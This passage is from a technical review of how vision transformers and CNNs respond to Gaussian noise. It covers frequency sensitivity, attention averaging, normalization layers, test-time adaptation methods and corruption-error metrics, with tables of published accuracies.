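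A patch embedding isn't enough either. MLP-Mixer takes raw patches as input, like a ViT, but mixes them with fixed trained weights instead of attention, and it also does badly on the high-frequency part. Perhaps a network needs both raw patches and attention, but the difference could also come from the training data, since the Mixer was trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet and ViT-B/16 was also trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k.

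The test is also biased because the attack tailors each change to the network. If a network relies on fine detail, the change is mostly high-frequency, so keeping only the low-frequency part leaves a weak attack. This may be why the hybrid ViTs and ConvNeXt-S score so well in that column.

### Removing noise or not using the detail?

A network can tolerate high-frequency noise either because it filters the noise out or because it never relied on those frequencies. The second explanation has some support. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) reports that ViTs use the high-frequency components of images less than CNNs do, and proposes a form of adversarial training to correct this. Shao and colleagues visualized the features from the first block of several networks and found clear edges and lines in the CNNs' features but hardly any in ViT-B/16's.

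High frequencies contain useful information. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested CNNs on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was above 50% on images with only high frequencies, in which a person can see almost nothing, and above 30% on images reduced to blobs of colour. A network that ignores fine detail tolerates noise better but loses some of this information.

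Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset and training method as well as the architecture. They measured this sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels.

ViTs tolerate high frequencies better than CNNs, but they don't always do better under Gaussian noise. In Paul and Chen's comparison, ViT-B/16 did worse than every CNN under the strongest Gaussian noise. Shao and colleagues tested Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 as a baseline for a denoising method, and found 5.0% accuracy for a small ViT and 6.0% for the ResNets. Both figures are far below the 42.4% that Kotyan and colleagues measured for ResNet-50 at σ = 0.26, so the noise probably wasn't on the same scale. Still, the ViT had no advantage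 until Shao and colleagues added a denoiser, which raised its accuracy to 64.8% and the ResNets' to 47.8%.

Results for one band may not carry over to white noise, because a network's response to many waves at once isn't the sum of its responses to each. Yin and colleagues added single waves with about the same power as Gaussian noise at σ = 0.07 to ImageNet photographs, and the most harmful waves lowered accuracy to below 30%. Kotyan and colleagues' ResNet-50 still labelled 70.5% of images correctly under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.08.

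### Token grouping

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022) propose in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* that attention removes noise by grouping tokens, for example into object and background, and averaging within each group. This is the favourable case in the beagle example.

To count the groups, they computed the dot product of every pair of tokens and arranged the results in a matrix. This matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue if all the tokens are the same and two if they form two distinct groups, so the number of large eigenvalues estimates the number of groups. They gave a small ViT an input of pure Gaussian noise and tracked this number and the size of the feature vectors from block to block, and both fell rapidly. In ResNet-50, the vectors' size fell less in total. It fell mainly at the downsampling steps and stayed level over the ordinary convolution blocks.

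However, an input of pure noise contains no objects to group. The measurements would be the same if all the tokens were simply becoming alike, which is the over-smoothing that Wang, Zheng and colleagues describe as a defect. Showing useful filtering would require adding noise to photographs and finding that the noise shrinks faster than the differences between objects.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues also compared networks on ImageNet-C. With the same DeiT recipe, a small ViT reached 58.0% average accuracy and an improved ResNet-50 reached 52.1%, though their clean accuracy was nearly equal. Their changes to ResNet-50 don't fit a smoothing explanation very well. The largest gain, from 43.9% to 50.1%, came from squeeze-and-excitation, which rescales whole channels and does not average neighbouring positions in its output. Replacing average pooling with strided convolution added another two points.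 These figures average over all the corruptions, so the effects on noise alone could differ.

### Residual connections

The block adds attention's output to each token's previous value. If attention averages all 196 tokens equally and passes their values on unchanged, token i goes from xᵢ to xᵢ + x̄, where x̄ is the average. The noise variance rises slightly, from τ² to τ²(1 + 3/196), but any component that all the tokens share doubles, so the noise becomes smaller relative to it.

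The block can also act as a high-pass filter, because its trained matrices can flip the sign of the average, and xᵢ − x̄ keeps only the differences between tokens. This is one possible reason attention raised the high frequencies in the early layers of Park and Kim's ViT. They point out that the theorem about attention matrices doesn't guarantee that complete attention blocks are low-pass.

The bypass matters less for ViT-B/16's final representation than for its patch tokens. The final representation comes from the class token, which starts the same for every image. Pixel noise can reach that token only through attention, so it has passed through at least one weighted average. ResNet-50's global average pooling also dilutes noise just before the last layer.

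### Smoothing tokens and smoothing pixels

Attention averages across patches, not across the pixels within a patch. A 14 × 14 grid of tokens can represent at most seven cycles across the image, while the image itself can hold 112. The patch embedding encodes all the finer detail as differences between the 768 numbers in each token.

Noise that has a high frequency in the pixels can therefore have a low frequency in the tokens. For example, a wave with 14 cycles across the image completes exactly one cycle per patch, so it adds the same pattern to every patch and the same vector to every token. Averaging over tokens leaves that vector unchanged. The same is true of waves with 28 or even 112 cycles. Only the patch embedding or the MLPs can remove such a wave.

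White noise is independent from patch to patch, so averaging over tokens does reduce it. But averaging reduces its low-frequency and high-frequency parts alike, as long as they differ between tokens, so it doesn't directly explain why ViTs tolerate noise at high pixel frequencies better than at low ones. The patch embedding and the features the network learns to use are more likely causes.

### Noise in the attention weights

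The averaging formula also assumes fixed attention weights, but noise changes them because it reaches the queries and keys as well as the values. Suppose all 196 tokens have equal scores on the clean image, and noise adds an independent normal error with standard deviation r to each score. For a large number of tokens, the noise variance of the output is about e^(r²) × τ²/196. At r = 1, this is 2.7 times the variance with fixed weights, the same as averaging only about 72 tokens equally.

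Noise in the attention weights can also shift the average. The same pixels affect a token's key and its value, so the noise in its score and value may have a correlation ρ. Tokens whose noise raises their score then get more weight, which shifts the average by ρrτ. With ρ = 0.5 and r = 1, the shift is 0.5τ, while the random part has a standard deviation of 0.13τ. Unlike the random part, the shift doesn't shrink as the number of tokens grows.

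Attention can therefore turn zero-mean noise into a systematic shift, much as ReLU and max pooling do. This is relevant to the variance collapse that Bao and colleagues found in CLIP's vision transformers, which have no max pooling. The calculation shows only that this effect is possible. Measuring the correlation between noise in the scores and noise in the values would show how large the effect is in a trained network.

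### Attention entropy under noise

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, measured how noise changes the spread of attention in ViT-B/16. They used the entropy of the weights,

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ,

averaged over all heads and tokens in a layer. Entropy is 0 when all the weight is on one token and reaches its maximum, ln 197 = 5.3, when the weights are equal.

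Gaussian noise and blur each shifted attention entropy one way in the early layers and the other way in the later layers. Gao and colleagues interpret this to mean that attention in corrupted images is more concentrated in the early layers and more spread out in the later ones. If so, the early layers average over fewer tokens, even though the noise is least diluted there. But the direction is uncertain, because they interpret the sign of the same difference the opposite way when discussing blur.

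Fine-tuning copies of the network on noisy images also raised their accuracy on new noisy images, and the strongest training noise raised it most. Yet the entropy of the fine-tuned networks differed from the original's mainly in layers 2 to 5, and the difference faded in later layers. Training can apparently make a ViT more robust to noise without much change in how widely its later layers average.

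Entropy is also an imperfect measure of noise reduction. If one token gets half the attention weight and 195 others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 3.3, the same as for equal weights on 28 tokens. But the noise variance is about τ²/4, the same as for equal weights on only four tokens. Reporting Σⱼ aᵢⱼ² alongside entropy would relate the measurements directly to noise.

### Training on noise and low-frequency corruptions

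Yin and colleagues studied what happens when training makes a CNN rely less on high frequencies. They trained one ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise of random strength, up to σ = 0.4, on every image, another with a low-pass filter on its input, and a third with AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations chosen for accuracy on clean images. They removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast changes because the test includes both. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet photographs, averaged over the five severities.

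| Images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 58.0 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 54.1 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 56.6 |

Training on noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 25 points but lowered it by about ten on fog and nine on reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues attribute these losses to the fact that fog and contrast changes have most of their energy at low frequencies, which a network depends on more once it has learned to ignore high ones. Consistent with this, when they added noise at only the lowest frequencies to CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

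The low-pass column shows that filtering alone helps little. The filter keeps frequencies up to 22 cycles per image, about 4% of the components, so it removes about 96% of the power of white noise, but accuracy under noise rises by only four points. The filter also removes useful detail, which partly explains the small gain and lowers clean accuracy by five points. The remaining noise is at the frequencies the network now relies on, and no low-pass filter can restore the contrast that clipping removes. Training on noise raises accuracy under noise much more, so it must teach the network more than to ignore high frequencies.

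The frequency explanation also fails in one of Yin and colleagues' experiments. They made "fog noise", random noise with the same average spectrum as the fog corruption, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies hold most of the information in a photograph.

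The trade-off between noise and fog isn't inevitable, since AutoAugment improved all five rows of the table. Gao and colleagues found no trade-off in their ViT either, as fine-tuning on noise left accuracy on blurred and clean images almost unchanged. But blur changes an image mainly by removing its high frequencies, although they describe it as a low-frequency corruption. Noise training didn't harm accuracy on defocus blur in Yin and colleagues' results either. Testing the fine-tuned ViT on fog and contrast would show whether it shares the CNN's weakness.

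## Does noise destroy the class information or displace it?

When a network mislabels a noisy image, the noise may have destroyed the information that identifies the class, or that information may still be in the final representation but displaced, so that the fixed last layer assigns the wrong label. Adjusting the trained network can recover the information only if it was displaced.

Gaussian noise both destroys and displaces class information, in proportions that depend on the network. Updating BatchNorm's statistics recovers at least two-fifths of the accuracy that a ResNet-50 loses on CIFAR-10-C, but in another test it made a ResNet-50 perform worse under the strongest noise in ImageNet-C. In a well-trained ViT, noise shifts all the final representations far in the same direction, yet undoing that shift hardly improves accuracy.

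### Which experiments tell them apart?

Suppose the last layer separates beagles from teapots using a single score. On clean images, beagles average +1 and teapots −1, the boundary is at 0, and the scores in each class follow a normal distribution. Noise can shift all the scores by the same amount, spread out the scores within each class, or do both. The separation ratio in the table is for this score.

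| | Scatter | Shift | Separation ratio | Accuracy | Accuracy after subtracting the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Shifted | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 75.0% | 97.7% |
| More scattered | 1 | 0 | 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73.9% | 84.1% |

In the last row, noise lowers accuracy by 24 points. Subtracting the shift recovers 10 of them. The other 14 are lost because the classes overlap, which moving the boundary can't undo.

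Five experiments can separate the two kinds of loss in a real network.

| Experiment | What changes | What it shows if accuracy recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Re-centre | One vector, subtracted from every final representation | A shared shift had displaced the information |
| Remove a subspace | A few directions, deleted from the final representation | The noise lay in directions that the classifier doesn't need |
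| Retrain only the last layer | W and b, fitted to labelled noisy images | The final representation still separates the classes, but with different boundaries |
| Recompute statistics | BatchNorm's means and variances throughout the network | Earlier layers still held the information |
| Retrain the whole network | All the weights | The pixels still hold the information |

The first three don't change the final representation, so if one of them recovers the class information, the representation still held it. Recomputing BatchNorm's statistics does change the representation, so the recovered information may have been missing from the original. A failed repair proves less than a successful one, because a different repair might have worked.

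### BatchNorm step by step

BatchNorm treats every channel separately. It turns a value z into

y = γ(z − μ)/√v + β,

where γ and β are trained numbers, and μ and v are the channel's mean and variance. (Software adds a tiny constant to v to avoid dividing by zero.) During training, the layer computes μ and v from the current batch, over all images and positions. It also keeps running averages of both. After training it uses these stored averages, so that an image's label doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. Noise changes the channel's actual mean and variance, but the layer still subtracts the clean mean and divides by the clean standard deviation.

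In a channel with a stored mean of 0, a stored variance of 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, noise might add 0.5 to the variance.

| | Stored statistics | Re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Output variance | 1.5 | 1 |
| Size of the signal, relative to clean | 1 | 1/√1.5 = 0.82 |
| Signal variance | 1 | 0.67 |
| Noise variance | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Signal variance/noise variance | 2 | 2 |

Re-estimating the statistics does not improve the signal-to-noise ratio, so any benefit must come from giving the later layers inputs in the same range as during training.

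The range matters because of the ReLU that follows. With β = −1, for example, a value passes the ReLU only if it lies more than one standard deviation above the channel's mean. If the values are normally distributed, 16% of them pass on clean images, and the average output is 0.08. If noise then adds 0.5 to the variance and offsets from earlier ReLUs add 0.5 to the mean, 34% of the values pass with stored statistics, and the average output rises to 0.28. Re-estimating the statistics returns both figures to their clean values.

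This correction works only on a shift that the images in a batch share, and it can also remove part of the signal. If every image in the batch were a beagle, BatchNorm would subtract whatever the beagles had in common.

### Re-estimating the statistics

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) re-estimated the batch-normalization statistics from unlabelled corrupted images and left the trained weights unchanged. Averaged over ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, and its mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 76% of clean images correctly, so this recovers roughly 31% of the accuracy lost to corruption. The mCE improved in every CNN family they tested, often by about ten points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), a concurrent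 paper, reports a significant improvement from the same technique.

The method doesn't need many images. Schneider and colleagues mixed the stored mean μₛ with the mean μₜ of n new images,

μ = (Nμₛ + nμₜ)/(N + n),

and did the same for the variance. N sets how many images the stored statistics count for. With N = 0, the network needed about eight images to beat its uncorrected version, and the gain levelled off after 16 to 32. With a suitable N, even a single image lowered the mCE to 71.4. One image can be enough to help because it supplies many values per channel, 12,544 of them in ResNet-50's stem, though only 49 in the last stage.

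The technique also helped a ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues had trained on adversarial noise, raising its average accuracy from 50.4% to 58.0%. But it didn't help networks pre-trained on very large datasets. A ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet alone improved from an mCE of 66.6 to 56.7, while the same design pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images stayed at about 52, and a larger version got slightly worse.

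These averages don't show the effect of noise separately, but two later papers do. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) covers CIFAR-10-C, and *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) covers ImageNet-C. The table gives ResNet-50's percentage accuracy at severity 5. The ImageNet-C figures also include re-centring, which on its own raised accuracy slightly.

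| | CIFAR-10-C, stored | CIFAR-10-C, re-estimated | ImageNet-C, stored | ImageNet-C, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.7 | 62.4 | 21.0 | 13.9 |
| Shot noise | 40.1 | 64.3 | 21.9 | 16.7 |
| Impulse noise | 35.7 | 57.3 | 21.9 | 13.8 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 57.4 | 74.0 | 23.7 | 31.5 |

On CIFAR-10-C, re-estimation nearly doubles accuracy under Gaussian noise. On ImageNet-C, it lowers accuracy under all three kinds of noise. Average accuracy across corruptions still rises by eight points because of gains on other corruptions, such as fog, where accuracy goes from 29.6% to 56.1%. We therefore can't assume that the gain Schneider and colleagues found applies to noise.

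One possible reason for the opposite results is that the noise in ImageNet-C is stronger, with 14 times the pixel variance. If noise added 8 to the variance of the channel above instead of 0.5, re-estimation would shrink the signal to a third of its size. Later layers might then do worse than they would with a full-sized signal and too much noise. The networks were also trained differently, and Murphy and colleagues used only 512 images per corruption. But the result isn't specific to their method, since three other adaptation methods also ended at about 14% under Gaussian noise.

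### CNNs without stored statistics

Some CNNs normalise without stored statistics. GroupNorm computes a mean and variance for each group of channels in each image. Filter-response normalisation (FRN) divides each channel by its root-mean-square value in that image, without subtracting a mean. Fuchs, Knoll and Pernkopf (*Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, 2021) trained ResNets with each method on clean images. The table gives their percentage accuracy; for noisy images, this is averaged over five severities.

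| Images | BatchNorm | GroupNorm | FRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 91.7 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian | 51.2 | 60.6 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C, shot | 63.5 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C, impulse | 60.7 | 68.7 | 67.1 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian | 36.0 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| ImageNet-C, shot | 33.7 | 38.1 | 33.0 |
| ImageNet-C, impulse | 31.3 | 37.1 | 31.3 |

On CIFAR-10, BatchNorm gives the best accuracy on clean images and the worst under noise. Gaussian noise lowers its accuracy by 40 points, compared with 28 for GroupNorm and 27 for FRN. On ImageNet-C, GroupNorm still beats BatchNorm by four to six points, but FRN has no advantage. FRN can't subtract an offset, which may hurt its accuracy, although it did no visible harm on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results come from one network per method, so the small difference between FRN and BatchNorm could be due to chance.

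A shift in the mean can greatly reduce accuracy, as in tests on handwritten digits (MNIST). Most of each image is black, so shot noise changes little, and the BatchNorm networks still labelled 97.7% of images correctly. Impulse noise raises the average brightness, and their accuracy fell to 37.9%, compared with 92% for networks with GroupNorm or FRN. Changing the brightness without adding noise lowered the BatchNorm networks' accuracy to 26.1%, while the GroupNorm networks stayed at 99.4%. In that case BatchNorm had displaced the information, since the digits were still easy to tell apart.

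GroupNorm provides only part of the benefit of re-estimating BatchNorm statistics, at least on average. Schneider and colleagues found an mCE of 72.4 for a ResNet-50 with GroupNorm, compared with 76.7 for BatchNorm with stored statistics and 62.2 with re-estimated ones.

Noise also changes the shape of a layer's distribution, which adjusting the mean and variance can't correct. To correct it, Fuchs and colleagues sorted all the activations in a layer and moved each one towards the average value at the same rank in clean training images. Under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, this raised accuracy from 51.2% to 58.9% with BatchNorm and from 60.6% to 63.3% with GroupNorm. The gains on ImageNet-C were 2.5 and 1.4 points. The correction keeps the activations in the same order, so it can't fix cases where noise has pushed a weak activation above a strong one. It also works on the whole layer at once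 and can distort individual channels, and it lowered the BatchNorm networks' accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by about a point.

### LayerNorm and its cost

If a token's 768 numbers have a variance of 1 and noise raises it to 1.5, LayerNorm divides them by √1.5 to restore a variance of 1. The signal shrinks to 0.82 of its original size, just as it does with re-estimated BatchNorm statistics. LayerNorm makes this correction for each token without a batch, so ViTs have it built in, while a BatchNorm network needs its statistics re-estimated.

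LayerNorm shrinks the signal more as the noise grows. The signal keeps 1/√(1 + q) of its size, where q is the ratio of noise variance to clean variance in a token, so at q = 4 it keeps 0.45. The noise shrinks by the same factor, which leaves each token's signal-to-noise ratio unchanged, but the balance between tokens changes. If a patch of plain sky gives a token with a clean variance of 0.1 and a beagle patch gives one with a variance of 1, adding noise of variance 0.5 to both makes noise 83% of the sky token's variance and 33% of the beagle token's. LayerNorm then scales both tokens to the same size. With a fixed scale, the sky token would have stayed smaller and added less noise to the attention averages.

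LayerNorm also doesn't remove uneven offsets, which shrink the signal further. For example, an offset that adds 1 to half of the token's numbers and subtracts 1 from the other half raises the variance by 1, and the signal falls from 0.82 to 1/√2.5 = 0.63 of its clean size. BatchNorm with re-estimated statistics would remove this offset, because each channel's mean over the images includes it. A ViT needs a separate step to remove it.

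### Re-centring a ViT's final representations

Murphy and colleagues' method, NEO, adds this step just before the last layer. It keeps a running average m̃ of the noisy images' final representations and computes the class scores as W(z − m̃) + b. Ideally, it would subtract only the difference between the noisy and clean averages, but it has no clean images to compute the latter. Murphy and colleagues use neural collapse theory to justify subtracting the whole average. In a fully collapsed network, trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, weight regularisation and balanced classes, the clean average is zero.

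Real ViTs don't collapse fully, but the approximation worked well in a ViT-B under the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The table gives the average cosine similarity between an image's clean vector and different versions of its noisy vector.

| Noisy vector | Similarity to the clean vector |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.44 |
| Minus the average noisy vector (NEO) | 0.49 |
| Minus the shift in the overall average | 0.51 |
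| Minus the shift in the overall average and in the class's own average | 0.64 |

Noise moves the vectors so far that they point away from their clean versions. One shared vector accounts for much of the change. After correcting for this vector and for the shifts in the class averages, the similarity between the noisy and clean vectors is still only 0.64. The rest of the change differs between images of the same class, so no shared correction can remove it.

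The effect on accuracy is much smaller. The next table gives percentage accuracy at severity 5 before and after re-centring, with reduced contrast for comparison.

| Network | Gaussian noise | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 33.4 → 36.0 | 16.0 → 19.7 |
| ViT-B | 57.0 → 57.7 | 32.6 → 58.2 |
| ViT-L | 63.1 → 64.5 | 39.7 → 42.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 21.0 → 23.1 | 9.2 → 10.6 |

ViT-B gains only 0.7 points under Gaussian noise, close to the margin of error, despite the large rise in cosine similarity. As in Bao and colleagues' model, a shared shift causes errors only if it overlaps with the differences between the classes' weight vectors. Most of ViT-B's shift under Gaussian noise must therefore lie in other directions. The shift under reduced contrast evidently affected the labels, since removing it recovered 26 points.

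The shift is largely the same for different classes, as Bao and colleagues' theorem assumes. When Murphy and colleagues computed the average from 50 images of a single class, accuracy on the other 999 classes rose by more than three points, averaged over the corruptions. Using 50 classes did not noticeably improve the result. Averages computed under one kind of noise also worked well under the others.

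### Moving representations back to their class

Chen and colleagues describe the damage image by image. They measure the distance between a final representation z and the last layer's weights w_c for class c, after scaling both to length 1:

d = ‖z/‖z‖ − w_c/‖w_c‖‖ = √(2 − 2cos θ),

where θ is the angle between them. Training brings this distance close to zero for the correct class. On mislabelled noisy images, the distance to the correct class was large and the distance to the predicted class was smaller. The gap widened as Gaussian noise grew stronger.

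They conclude that this misalignment is the main cause of the lost accuracy, but part of the result is true by definition. If the weight vectors have equal lengths and there is no bias, the network always predicts the class at the smallest distance, so a misclassified image must be closer to the wrong class than to the right one, whatever went wrong inside the network. The widening gap is more informative because it shows that errors under strong noise are not all close to the decision boundary.

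Their method, NCTTA, takes gradient steps on unlabelled noisy images. These pull each representation towards the class that looks most plausible from its distance and its predicted probability (or towards several such classes), and push it away from the rest. They also make the predictions more confident, as an earlier method called Tent does, and skip images whose predictions are too uncertain. Under Gaussian noise at severity 5, the accuracies were:

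| Network and test set | Unadapted | Statistics re-estimated | Tent | NCTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10-C | 33.7 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 70.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C | 34.9 | no BatchNorm | 51.9 | 57.6 |

For ResNet-50, re-estimating the statistics alone provides about three-quarters of the total gain. The ViT has no stored statistics to correct, yet it gains 23 points, so LayerNorm had not prevented all the displacement. The ViT reaches 52.3% even with one image per batch.

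The ViT's result also depends on its accuracy before adaptation. Murphy and colleagues' ViT-B already had 57.0% accuracy under the same noise, and the best of the eight adaptation methods they tested raised it to only 58.7%. Paul and Chen's ViT-B/16 started at 23.3%. The choice of checkpoint therefore matters more than adaptation, and good training can provide in advance most of the accuracy that adaptation would recover.

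### Removing the directions that corruption changes

Noise would cause no errors if it changed representations only in directions that the last layer ignores. In *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, Kirti and Zylberberg (2026) measured how much of the change is confined to such directions in a ResNet-18 that classifies microscope images of eight types of blood cell (BloodMNIST). They applied 11 kinds of corruption at five severities and subtracted the final representation of each clean image from that of its corrupted version. They then split the differences into a part inside the space spanned by the class signal and a part outside it.

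In an ordinarily trained network, 61% of the corruption variance was inside the class-signal space. That space has at most eight of the representation's 512 dimensions, so if the changes were random, less than 2% of their variance would be there. Removing the main corruption directions lowered accuracy because it also removed part of the signal.

Kirti and Zylberberg then trained networks with a penalty that discourages this overlap. With Σ_W as the covariance of the representations around their class means, and equally common classes, the penalty is proportional to

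Σ_c m_cᵀ Σ_W m_c,

which is the scatter within classes along the directions of the class means m_c. Scatter in other directions costs nothing. The penalty uses only the training images, but it also changed how the network responded to corruption. Only 16% of the corruption variance now fell inside the class-signal space, and average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 57.9% to 61.0%, with almost no loss on clean ones.

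In these networks, removing ten directions estimated on separate validation images raised accuracy from 60.9% to 69.3%. Estimating the directions on the test images themselves gave 76.4%, but this figure is optimistic because the correction was fitted to the same images used to test it. Both approaches need clean and corrupted versions of the same images, which someone with a noisy camera rarely has.

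A correction for one corruption may not work on another. When Kirti and Zylberberg estimated the directions from one corruption and removed them from images with a different one, they found that the subspaces were largely specific to each corruption. This is consistent with the similar shifts that Murphy and colleagues found for different kinds of noise, because different kinds of noise resemble one another more than noise resembles blur. The blood-cell results average over all 11 corruptions, and the penalty helped most with blur and changes in brightness or colour, so these results are weak evidence about Gaussian noise.

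### How much does each repair recover?

The table gives the estimated share of the lost accuracy that each repair recovers. The estimates for ImageNet-C re-centring are based on assumed clean accuracies of 76% for ResNet-50 and 84.5% for ViT-B, which Kim and colleagues found for a similar model. Entries marked "at least" are based on an assumed clean accuracy of 100%, which makes the loss as large as possible.

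| Repair | Network | Test | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated statistics | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian | At least 43% |
| Re-estimated statistics and re-centring | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C, Gaussian | None; accuracy falls |
| Re-centring | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C, Gaussian | About 4% |
| Re-centring | ViT-B | ImageNet-C, Gaussian | About 3% |
| NCTTA | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian | At least 56% |
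| NCTTA | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C, Gaussian | At least 34% |
| Removing ten directions | ResNet-18 with the penalty | BloodMNIST, 11 corruptions | 23% |

The high shares come from repairs that change the network's internal layers. Re-centring, which doesn't change those layers, recovers very little under Gaussian noise in either architecture. So by the last layer, much of the information is either gone or displaced in a way that a single shift can't correct. Retraining only the last layer on labelled noisy images would help to distinguish these possibilities, but none of these studies did so. Murphy and colleagues tested T3A, which adjusts the last layer using predicted labels, and it left ViT-B at 56.7%. However, they used only 512 images for 1,000 classes, which is too few for a fair test.

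### What is left in the pixels?

Retraining the whole network shows how much information the noisy pixels still hold. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) started with two copies of a ViT-B/16 pre-trained without labels. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed and processed clean images. The other, the student, received noisy versions of the same images and learned to reproduce the teacher's class token, patch tokens and attention weights. The researchers then fine-tuned the student on labelled noisy images from 100 ImageNet classes. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same labelled images without first training it to match the teacher.

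| Noise level | Fine-tuning only | Distillation, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| σ = 0.5 | 82.6% | 84.6% |

Noise at σ = 0.5 is stronger than anything in ImageNet-C, yet the pixels still held enough information to label at least 84.6% of the images correctly. The task has 100 classes, which makes it easier than full ImageNet, but ordinary networks clearly fail at noise levels that leave much of the class information intact. Most of the recovery comes from training on noise, and distillation adds one or two points. Matching the class token alone gave 84.1% at the same noise level, so matching the patch tokens and attention weights as well added little. The method needs a separate network for each type of distortion.

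No repair or retraining can recover information that the noisy pixels no longer contain. Suppose two known images differ only in one 16 × 16 patch, by 0.02 in each of its 768 values. The distance between them is D = 0.02 × √768 = 0.55. Ignoring clipping, the best possible rule chooses whichever image is closer to the noisy one. It is right with probability Φ(D/2σ), which is 99.97% at σ = 0.08, 77% at σ = 0.38 and 71% at σ = 0.5. If the same difference of 0.02 covered the whole 224 × 224 image, the rule would almost never be wrong, even at σ = 0.5. Noise can therefore destroy faint, local detail at levels where equally faint but widespread differences are still detectable.

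Alexis and colleagues' results on other images fit this pattern. At σ = 0.5, their distilled network reached 92.1% on STL-10, a set of ten everyday classes such as animals and vehicles, but only 65.2% on detecting tumours in microscope images of tissue. Fine-tuning without distillation gave 55.9% on the tumour task, not far above the 50% expected from guessing if the two classes are equally common. Tumour detection probably depends on fine detail that the noise largely destroyed, although a better-trained network might find more of it.

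## What should a noise robustness test measure and report?

A noise test should report accuracy at every noise level and describe exactly how the noisy images were made. An average over many corruptions can't show whether a CNN or a ViT is more robust to Gaussian noise. Published accuracies for one network under nominally the same noise differ by more than 20 points. Representation measures can help explain a loss of accuracy, but the best recent attempt to predict robustness from the geometry of clean images did not work for corruptions. Good results on Gaussian noise are weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of corruption, especially if the network was trained on noise.

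### Corruption error and relative corruption error

The corruption error (CE) divides a network's errors on one corruption by AlexNet's, and the mCE averages the result over 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds. With E for the network's error rates and E₀ for AlexNet's, as before,

relative CE(c) = 100 × Σₛ [E(c, s) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E₀(c, s) − E₀(clean)].

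The relative mCE is the average of the relative CEs.

For Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error over the five severities is 88.6%, according to *VITA* (2022), and its clean error is 43.5%. ResNet-50 has a CE of 80, so its average error is 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9%, up from 23.9% on clean images. Its relative CE is

100 × (70.9 − 23.9)/(88.6 − 43.5) = 104.

ResNet-50 is clearly better than AlexNet by CE and slightly worse by relative CE. It makes fewer errors under noise, but it loses 47 points of accuracy, while AlexNet loses 45. ResNet-50 still keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy, 38% of 76.1%, compared with a fifth of 56.5% for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich's finding that ResNets were hardly more robust than AlexNet is based on relative mCE (105.0 for ResNet-50), so it depends on measuring robustness by points lost.

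Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruptions unequal weights. AlexNet's average error under JPEG compression is only 60.7%, so ten extra points of error add 16 to a network's CE for JPEG compression but 11 for Gaussian noise. In the relative version, they add 58 and 22 respectively. These weights come from the weaknesses of a 2012 network and are unrelated to how often each corruption occurs.

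### Equal averages with unequal noise robustness

Two of the networks in Paul and Chen's comparison have nearly the same average accuracy at severity 5 but very different accuracies under Gaussian noise.

| Network | Gaussian noise | Average of the other 14 corruptions | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x3 (CNN) | 36.0 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 23.5 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

The ViT is 12.5 points worse under Gaussian noise, but a lead of 1.5 points on each of the other 14 corruptions is enough to put it ahead overall.

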